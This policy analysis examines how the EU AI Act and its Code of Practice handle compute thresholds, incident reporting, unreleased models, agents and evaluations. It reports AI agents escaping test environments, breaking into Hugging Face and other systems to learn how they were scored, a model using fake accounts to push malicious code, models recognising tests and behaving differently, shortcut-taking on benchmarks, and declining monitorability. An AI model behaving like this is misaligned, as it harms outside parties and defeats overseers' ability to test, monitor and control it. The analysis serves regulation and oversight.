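The two thresholds in the guidelines are the easiest to change, although they determine whether a company has any duties under Chapter V. The higher threshold is in the law itself. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect advances in the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

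Training compute is roughly six times a model's parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the law would no longer presume that this model had high-impact capabilities. Its provider could then stop applying the Safety and Security chapter to it, unless the model still met the Act's definition or the Commission designated it. The provider would remain a signatory, but the chapter's ten commitments would no longer apply to any of its models.

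Keeping the threshold at 10^25 operations also changes who is covered. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies cross it, including some whose models are well behind the frontier. But if a new training method halved the compute needed for a given ability, a model just below the threshold could go uncovered despite matching an older one that had used almost 2 × 10^25 operations.

The chairs argued that the number mattered less than the definition behind it. In their view, the core of systemic risk is that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a provider whose model was at the frontier in July 2025 could try to show that the model no longer is. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs asked for a fast and reliable procedure for such challenges. They also suggested that the Commission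 publish enforcement priorities limiting the systemic-risk duties to dangers specific to the frontier. Such priorities would not change the law, but providers further behind could expect much less attention from the supervisor.

### A four-way test for new problems

When a new problem appears, officials and companies can work through four possibilities, starting with the one that changes least.

| Result | When it applies | Example |
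|---|---|---|
| The present text covers it | A measure already addresses the problem, or does so when read by its purpose | A model's written reasoning becomes harder for people to follow |
| Guidance is enough | The text covers the subject, but companies need to know what it requires now | Which testing methods count as state-of-the-art for cyberattacks |
| The Code needs a formal update | The text is silent or sets the wrong rule, and the Act already contains the underlying duty | Adding a fifth risk to the four that every signatory must assess |
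| The Act needs an amendment | Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 contains the duty | Requiring official approval before a company releases a model |

The present text already covers some newer concerns about frontier AI. Uuk reported that the Commission had asked about frontier models becoming harder to monitor. Measure 7.5 already requires Model Reports to describe material changes in the risk landscape, and one of its examples is reasoning that humans find less legible. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, since the chapter's sources of risk already include the ability to learn new tasks and collusion between AI systems.

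Guidance is the better tool when everyone accepts that a measure applies but people disagree about what it requires. The scientific panel's findings on evaluations and cyber risk could help the AI Office say which methods are now out of date. The findings could also affect companies directly. Under Measure 2.1, when signatories list the risks their models might pose, they must take account of relevant information that the AI Office or the panel publishes.

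A formal update is necessary if the AI Office wants all signatories to treat a new danger the same way. Every signatory must assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company must also look for other systemic risks, but it decides for itself which ones its model poses. Although guidance could urge companies to take a fifth danger seriously, they would still make that decision themselves unless the danger were added to the list.

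The Code cannot add legal duties that are missing from the Act. Providers could promise in a revised Code to wait for official approval before every release, but the Commission could not fine a provider for refusing to make that promise. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create a general approval requirement.

One problem can need more than one of these remedies. The chairs considered protection for whistleblowers too weak in 2025 and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel, which it could do without changing either text. The chapter already mentions informing staff about whistleblower protection every year and not retaliating against them, but only as examples of a healthy risk culture. Guidance could explain how much weight officials give these examples, and a formal update could turn them into firm commitments. Only legislation could give employees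 of every AI company the right to go to court after reporting a danger that broke no existing rule.

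## Incidents during testing and models kept in-house

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The Code has detailed rules on reporting serious incidents. But the model that played the largest part in the break-in had never been on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such a model.

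### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the breach came from its own agents (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

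Other companies had similar incidents. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the exercise. Two more OpenAI cases became public. In May its models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki.

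### What counts as a serious incident

The reporting duty in Article 55 covers only serious incidents. Under Article 3(49), which Agent Liability EU summarises, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

- death or serious damage to someone's health;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
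- serious damage to property or the environment.

Hacking is not on the list. Commitment 9 of the Code mentions it separately and gives it its own deadline.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
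| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The initial report describes the harm, the victims, the model and the company's response. The company can send its root cause analysis later. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission's published template for these reports also includes this point.

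The separate deadline for hacking leaves open whether every serious breach is a serious incident. Measure 9.3 only sets deadlines, and under the chapter's glossary the Act's definitions take precedence. A company could argue that a break-in falls outside Article 3(49) if it harmed nobody's health, property or rights, so the five-day deadline never applied. The Commission's guidelines take the opposite view, but a court could disagree with them. Neither the Code nor the guidelines specify how bad a breach has to be.

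OpenAI's own reporting shows how uncertain the threshold is.

| Incident | Known effect | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents compromised part of the platform's infrastructure | OpenAI notified EU authorities |
| RubyGems | Models left the test environment and interacted with an outside service | No formal report when the Commission was asked in September |
| German wiki | Nothing stolen and no measurable harm shown | OpenAI filed a report |

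In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Soares describes the report as required, but Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. OpenAI reported the wiki incident anyway, perhaps out of caution after a summer of bad publicity.

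The Code also recognises near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company must consider them when it reassesses its Framework or a Model Report, but it doesn't have to report each one. If it later has a serious incident, its report must include any connected pattern of near misses that its monitoring detected. The AI Office could therefore learn about a series of harmless escapes only after a harmful one. That would be a poor result if reporting is meant to give early warning. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning first among the objectives of the parallel reporting duty for high-risk AI systems.

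### Why the next incident might not be reportable

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's text supports their conclusion in five steps:

1. The duty to report falls on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market, and OpenAI had done so well before July 2026.
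2. At least one model in the break-in was itself on the market. Arnold and Llerena distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from the unreleased model, which implies that OpenAI had released Sol.
3. The Act's exemption for research and testing ends when a company places the model on the market, so it doesn't protect later tests of that model.
4. The break-in was a serious incident, at least on the Commission's view that serious cyberattacks count.
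5. Indirect involvement is enough, so Sol's part made the incident reportable even if the unreleased model did more.

The argument depends on which models OpenAI was testing. If it had tested only the unreleased one, the second step would fail, even though Hugging Face could have suffered the same breach. Some doubt remains even about the July incident, because MLex (2026) describes the models that left the test environment simply as unreleased. The duty might also not cover an attack that caused little damage, if a court read Article 3(49) more narrowly than the Commission does.

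### The exemption for research and testing

The opposing view is that the Act does not cover testing before release at all. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act's definitions also support this view, and Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, combines three of them. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Before then, on this reading, the Act does not regulate the model, so there is no incident to report.

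Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts disagree about what the AI Office can do with a model that its developer is still testing.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception fits an accidental escape badly, even when the agents attack a real company outside the laboratory. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

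Other parts of the Act give the Commission better arguments. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. Under Recital 115, a provider should report a serious incident caused by the development or use of a model. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training, until the model is retired.

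The timing of reports also supports the Commission's position. Suppose that a model breaks into another firm's systems in March, during testing, and its developer releases it in June. If the duties began only at release, the developer could stay silent for three months before having to report the incident "without undue delay". Reporting in March makes more sense, but the developer may not know then whether it will ever release the model.

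These are good reasons to cover incidents during testing, but they are a weaker basis for a fine, because the definition expressly excludes research models and a recital cannot override it. The Commission would have a fairly strong case if an incident involved a released model, but a doubtful one if every model involved was unreleased.

Signatories have promised more than the Act clearly requires. In Commitment 9, they agree to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release, according to the chapter's first recital. The signatory in the earlier example, whose next model broke out during testing in March 2028, should therefore report the break-in under the 2025 text as well. If it refused, it would probably be breaking its promise, though it could still argue that the Act's narrower definition of a model also applies to the Code.

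Other laws may apply where the AI Act doesn't. Gori gives the example of the Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer defend itself by arguing that it lost control of the product unwillingly. He asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it.

### Models that never leave the company

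The testing exemption ends when a company releases its model. But companies never release some models, and may still use them every day to write software or help build later models.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still apply to unreleased models. She cites a technical report in which OpenAI says that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role at Hugging Face. She considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because this often happens entirely inside a company.

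Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines four ways of reading the Act to include such models, along with the objections. His memorandum, the Commission's guidelines and the Act's recitals together supply the main premises for Andrš's conclusion:

1. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* explains that this arguably reaches internal systems built on a general-purpose model.
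2. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into a system it puts into service has placed that model on the market.
3. The research exemption covers only the time before any deployment, internal or external, on the reading that Apollo Research gives Article 2(8). It would end once employees started using the model for ordinary work.
4. The Commission's guidelines, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* sets out, count some internal use as placing a model on the market. The internal process must be essential for providing a product or service to others, or must affect the rights of people in the EU.
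5. Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

A model that writes and checks most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe could well satisfy the fourth premise. So might a model that screens users' conversations for misuse, because it affects their rights. A model that only suggests experiments to researchers would be much harder to include, even if it was the company's most capable.

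The strongest objection is that a company that uses its own model isn't supplying it to anyone. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use" on the EU market in the course of commercial activity. "Putting into service" could fill the gap, but it applies to AI systems and requires use in the Union. A research model that runs only in California would meet neither definition. The exclusion of research models also applies, and the word "always" in a recital can't override it. Apollo Research accepts that internal models are "not obviously" within the Act's scope and contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly mentions internal deployment.

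The objection holds for a model used only for research outside the EU. It is weaker when a company needs the model to provide a service in Europe, because the Commission has published an interpretation that covers that case.

The Code contains more about in-house use than the Act does. According to the chapter reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory's Framework must take account of the models the signatory is developing or using, as well as those on the market. The glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. Measure 4.2, which requires risks to be acceptable, therefore covers development and in-house use as well as release. For most purposes, the glossary also treats different versions of a model as one model, including the most advanced version and versions with few safeguards. A company that sells a restricted version and keeps a more powerful one for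 its own staff must assess both.

The Code ties its most demanding checks, the full risk assessment and the Model Report, to a model's release. Suppose a company finishes a new model in January, uses it for AI research all year and never releases it. Under the Code, the company should still run quick tests at suitable points and keep the risks acceptable by its own criteria. But no release would trigger the full assessment, and the AI Office would receive no Model Report on it. The Office might see indirect signs of the model, because the report on a released model describes how the company plans to develop that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

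### The Commission's response

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These measures are less useful against a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and is using a different one. He wants regulators to clarify what safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

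The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic began with documents both companies had provided voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen had told the scientific panel on 9 October that the Office's first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether the models ran in environments they couldn't escape.

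Uuk reported that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The question about the EU matters legally because the Act concerns risks with a significant impact on the Union market. An attack on an American company in an American data centre would fit that description less easily.

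Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing to open them, perhaps that month. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) said on 6 December that the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

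Bloomberg's sources also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. This would give the Commission a possible legal basis in the duty to assess risks from a model's development, and it wouldn't need to show that a company had reported an incident late. It could strengthen the case by examining whether providers of models already on the market had foreseen what those models might do in a test.

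The Hugging Face break-in happened about two weeks before the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August 2026. OpenAI could therefore object to a fine for conduct in July, although the duties had applied since August 2025. Failures that continued after 2 August 2026 would be easier to penalise, including a failure to report an incident that a company discovered later.

### What would close each gap

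The four-way test gives different answers for these problems.

| Gap | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A released model causes serious harm during a test | No new text, though guidance could confirm the duty | The exemption ends at release, and Commitment 9 covers the whole lifecycle |
| It is unclear how serious a breach must be | Guidance | The duty to report exists, and companies disagree about the threshold |
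| Companies don't have to report each near miss | Formal update | Commitment 9 requires individual reports only for serious incidents |
| No outsider has to investigate an incident | Formal update | The Code asks only for the company's own analysis of the cause |
| A model used only in-house may never get a full risk assessment | Formal update | The Code requires one before release, not before internal use |
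| A model causes harm before release | Guidance now, a change in the Act for certainty | The Act's definition excludes models in research and development |
| A company uses a model only for its own research | A change in the Act | Neither the Code nor guidance can extend the law to a model it excludes |

Guidance on severity would be the quickest to produce. The AI Office could publish examples, perhaps using the facts of RubyGems and the German wiki, and state which ones it would expect a company to report within five days. A court could still choose a higher threshold, but companies would know what the AI Office wanted.

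A rule on near misses would need limits, because agents may try forbidden actions many times in an ordinary week of testing. The Code could require a short notice only when a model gets past a barrier meant to contain it and reaches an outside network, whether or not it does any damage there. The Act doesn't expressly require such notices. Signatories could promise them as part of assessing and reducing risk, but the Commission would struggle to fine a company just for missing one.

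GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules didn't require an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In California, officials said the incident didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited in scope, and they left important questions unanswered. A revised Commitment 9 could require an independent investigation after the most serious incidents, with the results going to the AI Office. Companies would probably accept this more readily if the investigators could keep security details confidential.

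A formal update could require the full assessment before a company's staff start using a new in-house model widely, and a Model Report soon afterwards. This requirement would be most useful where the Act already covers the model or the company sells another version of it. In other cases, a company could sign the update and still argue that its research model isn't a "model" under the Code, because the Act's definition takes precedence.

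Only Parliament and the Council can remove that argument. They could amend Article 2(8) so that the exemption no longer covers a model with systemic risk once it harms someone outside the company, or once the company starts using it for its own work. Limiting the change to harm to outsiders would keep ordinary experiments exempt and might meet less resistance. Lawmakers and lawyers were already debating in September whether to update the Act for models still in testing, according to MLex. The Commission would have to propose any amendment, and its spokesperson said the same month that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

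## AI agents and models that recognise when they are tested

Extending the Code to more models would achieve little if its method of assessing them no longer worked. The Safety and Security chapter relies heavily on tests that companies run before release. These tests have become harder to interpret since 2025 because AI agents now work for long periods and in large groups, and many frontier models detect that they may be in a test.

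### How a signatory assesses a model

The full risk assessment that a signatory completes before release has four steps, set out in the chapter that the Future of Life Institute reproduces:

1. **Identify the risks.** The company starts from the five types of risk in Appendix 1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists the risks its model could pose and examines their possible sources. The appendix names 37 sources: 14 capabilities (what a model can do), 10 propensities (what it tends to do) and 13 other factors, such as access to tools. The four specified risks go on the list whatever the company finds.
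2. **Analyse each risk.** The company gathers outside information, such as incident records, and tests the model under Appendix 3. Its estimate of the probability and severity of harm can be a number or simply a word such as "moderate".
3. **Compare the result with the risk tiers.** For the four specified risks, the company must use measurable tiers based on capabilities, and may add propensities. Its safety margin has to cover safeguards that might fail as well as weak tests.
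4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** If it isn't, the company reduces it and starts again.

Suppose a company's highest tier for cyberattacks covers models that can break into a well-defended network without human help. In testing, its new model completes most of the steps but never the whole attack. Before concluding that the model is below the tier, the company has to ask whether better tools or more computing time would have let the model finish the attack, and its safety margin should reflect the answer.

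Appendix 3 sets the standard for these tests. They must be reproducible and have internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate in the test setting. They also need external validity, so that the results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the latter case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty.

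These rules apply only to the full assessment, not to the quick tests a company runs at other points in a model's life.

### Agents that work for days and in groups

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision. The drafters clearly had agents in mind, since Appendix 1 includes the abilities to operate autonomously and plan far ahead, and the tendencies to collude or conflict with other AI systems. The chapter therefore already covered the kind of danger seen when OpenAI's agents coordinated in the Hugging Face break-in.

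Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code requires extensive measures on cybersecurity and against the malicious use of agents, a subject the Act covers only briefly. They direct most of their criticism at the Act, but much of it also applies to the Code. In their view, the Act assumes that a model's risks stay fairly stable after release and that responsibility can be clearly divided among the companies involved. They warn that giving providers wide discretion could weaken the limits on agents, and that supervisors who check only intermittently lack the means to intervene in what agents do. Under the Code, the AI Office normally gets a report at release and an update within six months, but an agent can do a great deal of damage within hours.

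Agents are hard to test because one that does well in one setting can fail at the same task in another. Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine in its own offices, where it lost money. An improved version, with a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better there. But when the same system ran a vending machine in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

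Appendix 3 already deals with part of this problem. It requires tests to match the way the company expects people to use the model, including the software and tools around it. Tests must also account for how people use similar models, if the company knows about those uses and can't rule them out for its own model. If customers run hundreds of copies of a model together, a company that tests one copy at a time probably falls short of the 2025 text. Guidance could confirm this without changing the wording.

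Appendix 3 gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. If a single run takes five business days, four consecutive runs would fill that period and leave no time for design or analysis. Testers can run several at once, and the appendix requires enough computing power for that, but agents that work for days will often need a longer testing period. Because the 20 days are only an example, the AI Office can already expect more.

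Groups of agents from different companies are a harder problem. Appendix 1 lists interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk, but Appendix 3 doesn't require joint tests, and the chapter's recitals merely recognise the advantages of sharing methods and infrastructure. The state-of-the-art wording does little to help, because each company can truthfully say that it used the best methods it could use on its own. An explicit requirement to take part in joint tests would fill this gap. Companies would resist giving competitors access to unreleased models, so the tests would probably have to use versions already on the market.

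Realistic tests can also harm people outside them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

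Appendix 3 pushes companies towards this kind of realism, because their testers have to keep up with the people who might misuse a model. The chapter's containment rule is much narrower. It is part of a commitment on theft and unauthorised access, and it calls for sandboxes (isolated environments) to keep a model from copying itself out of the company. It doesn't mention protecting outsiders from a model still in testing. The general duty to use appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life probably covers this, but after the incidents of 2026 it deserves its own measure. A revised Code could require real-time monitoring and strict limits on outside access whenever a company tests agents for dangerous abilities, and leave the technical design to the company.

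### When a model suspects a test

The drafters also foresaw that models might recognise tests. Appendix 1 includes a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated", and the glossary's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately does worse.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This figure is a share of runs in a single pre-deployment test, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. It presumably includes runs in which the model only briefly suspected an evaluation as well as runs in which it firmly concluded it was in one.

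The figure therefore measures suspicion and doesn't show how often the model behaved differently as a result. Interpreting it also requires a comparison with ordinary use. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of its everyday work, its test results might still be a fair guide to its everyday behaviour.

The figure matters to the Code because of external validity, meaning whether test results hold in real use. If a company shows that its model refused every harmful request in testing, the AI Office needs to know whether the model would also refuse them in use. The result is poor evidence that it would if the model refused only because it suspected a test.

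When a model recognises that it is being tested, evidence about its propensities is weakened more than evidence about its capabilities. Risk tiers are based on capabilities, which a model might hide but can't fake. Appendix 3 therefore requires testers to minimise the risk of deception. Once a model is able to cause serious harm, the company's argument for releasing it depends partly on showing that the model doesn't tend to do so, and good behaviour in a test it has recognised is weak evidence of that.

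It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect in a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. When a task that tempts a model to cheat included a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one especially telling scenario, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

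In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was not. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks testers want to see it finish a job no matter what might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

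The two results don't necessarily conflict, because peralice's added line also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring. Together they suggest that recognising a test can distort a model's results in either direction, and that a supervisor can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment.

Anthropic has also looked for signs that awareness of a test shaped concrete choices by Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal states. Its reviewers found signs strong enough to count in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because readers need to know whether test awareness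 made the safety results look too good or too bad.

Even well-informed experts can disagree about what a test result means. In AISI's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The AI Office would face the same difficulty if a company reported that its new model had passed a test the old one failed.

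Bad results are easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. A signatory should therefore not dismiss a bad result in its Model Report on that ground.

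*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated.

The 2025 text already requires a signatory to update its Model Report if developments materially undermine the external validity of its evaluations and, with it, the case for accepting the risk. Its safety margin must also allow for the limits of its tests. A signatory that learns that its model recognised most of those tests must therefore revise its conclusions.

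But Appendix 3 doesn't expressly require a company to measure how often its model recognises tests, or to compare the model's behaviour in tests and in use. The state-of-the-art wording arguably requires the comparison now, because OpenAI has published a method for it and has started tracking the difference. Another company could reply that one laboratory's method, published in November 2026, is still unproven. An explicit requirement to report the recognition rate and the comparison, and to explain how the company obtained them, would settle the matter. It shouldn't set a maximum recognition rate, because that would reward a company whose model still recognised tests but had stopped mentioning it.

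### Models that are harder to monitor

Unreliable tests would matter less if companies could dependably catch bad behaviour after release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Companies now commonly use a second AI model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

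Monitoring is also becoming less dependable. In its tests of frontier models, AISI has tracked the properties that make monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about this in November, before AISI published these results. According to Uuk, the question was part of a request about the companies' recent safety incidents, which suggests that officials see a connection between the two.

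The chapter mainly requires "appropriate" monitoring and lists optional methods, such as monitoring parts of a model that outsiders can't see, including hidden reasoning. After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators access to a model's written reasoning, if it is available and the model doesn't qualify as similarly safe. But no measure requires a company to keep its models as easy to monitor as they were. A company could report to the AI Office that a model had become harder to monitor and release it anyway, if it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

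But it would have to justify that judgment. Appendix 3 requires companies to test how well their safeguards work and consider how likely that is to change. A company whose case for release depends on monitoring can't assume that methods that worked on its last model will work on the next. In that situation, the existing wording already requires better methods or a case that relies less on monitoring.

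An explicit requirement to report on monitorability could still give the AI Office earlier warning of a decline. Before each release, a signatory could compare the new model's monitorability with its predecessor's and report the result, even if it considered the change minor. Several small declines might add up to a large one that no single Model Report had described as material. Setting a fixed minimum level of monitorability would be premature, because many monitoring techniques are new and researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

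### Whether the Code should name methods

Leaving methods open helps because a fixed test can become outdated well before the next review of the Code, as FrontierMath did. Test recognition is another reason to leave them open, because a test named in the Code would be public, and so would its purpose. If a model's behaviour depends on the purpose it infers for a test, as Hsu and Arnesen found, a famous test with a known purpose could be among the least informative.

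Best practice is also unsettled. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. AISI wants to develop better ones with companies and thinks they could later inform formal standards, but it isn't seeking to mandate them. If the Code named a method now, companies might keep using it after researchers had found something better. The chapter's recitals instead recognise that alternative methods with equal or better safety results can advance the state of the art.

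But an open standard is hard to enforce. To show that a company's tests were not "at least state-of-the-art", the Commission would have to establish what the state of the art was at the time and prove that the tests fell short of it. The company knows its model far better than the Commission does and could probably find a respected expert to defend its choice. If the Code required a specific test, officials would only have to check whether the Model Report contains the result.

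Leaving methods open also makes results hard to compare. AISI's 96% and Anthropic's 43% both concern Mythos 5.2, but AISI counted suspicion, while Anthropic counted signs that awareness shaped a choice. If two companies reported figures like these for their own models, the AI Office couldn't tell which had the bigger problem. The open letter to EU leaders in Uuk's newsletter raises a related concern, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

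The best compromise is to specify what companies must measure and report, but let them choose how. The chapter already does this in places. For example, a Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, whatever method the company used, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples that included the model's reasoning would almost certainly reveal a behaviour as common as the suspicion AISI recorded. But they would miss a behaviour that occurred in only one run in ten about 59% of the time, so officials should ask for larger samples when looking for rare behaviours.

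The AI Office could list suitable methods in guidance and replace them when they become outdated, but adding the new reporting duties would require a formal update.

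## Keeping the Code current versus keeping it predictable

A formal update could close several gaps in the Code, such as the lack of a requirement to report near misses. But it would change the text that companies have organised their compliance around and that officials use to judge them. Three related principles of EU law limit how suddenly authorities can change the rules. They would give a provider some protection, but not a right to keep the text it signed.

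### What EU law protects

Legal certainty is the broadest principle. Hofmann explains in *General Principles of EU law and EU administrative law* that rules must be clear and foreseeable, and that people must be able to find out exactly what their rights and obligations are. In one case, the authorities in Vienna refused to let Mr Heinrich board an aircraft with a tennis racquet. The EU had not published the annex listing the articles that passengers couldn't take on board, and the Court of Justice held that nobody could enforce an unpublished list against individuals. By the same reasoning, the AI Office would struggle to fine a company for ignoring an expectation that officials had mentioned only in a closed meeting of the Signatory Taskforce.

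The principle of legitimate expectations protects a person's reliance on an authority's assurances if the reliance is justified, the change affects that person's interests, and those interests outweigh the EU's interest in making the change. It doesn't protect reliance on a promise not to enforce the law. The Commission's first-year promise not to "reproach" signatories for violating the Act is therefore safest to read as a statement of enforcement priorities.

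Non-retroactivity means new rules generally don't apply to past conduct. EU law can make exceptions if it does so clearly and the public interest is strong enough, but courts are stricter about retroactive penalties.

| Principle | What a provider that followed the old text gets | What it doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | A new text whose demands and starting date it can find out in advance | A text that never changes |
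| Legitimate expectations | Protection for reliance on a precise assurance, such as a published end date for the old text | A claim based on the Commission's silence |
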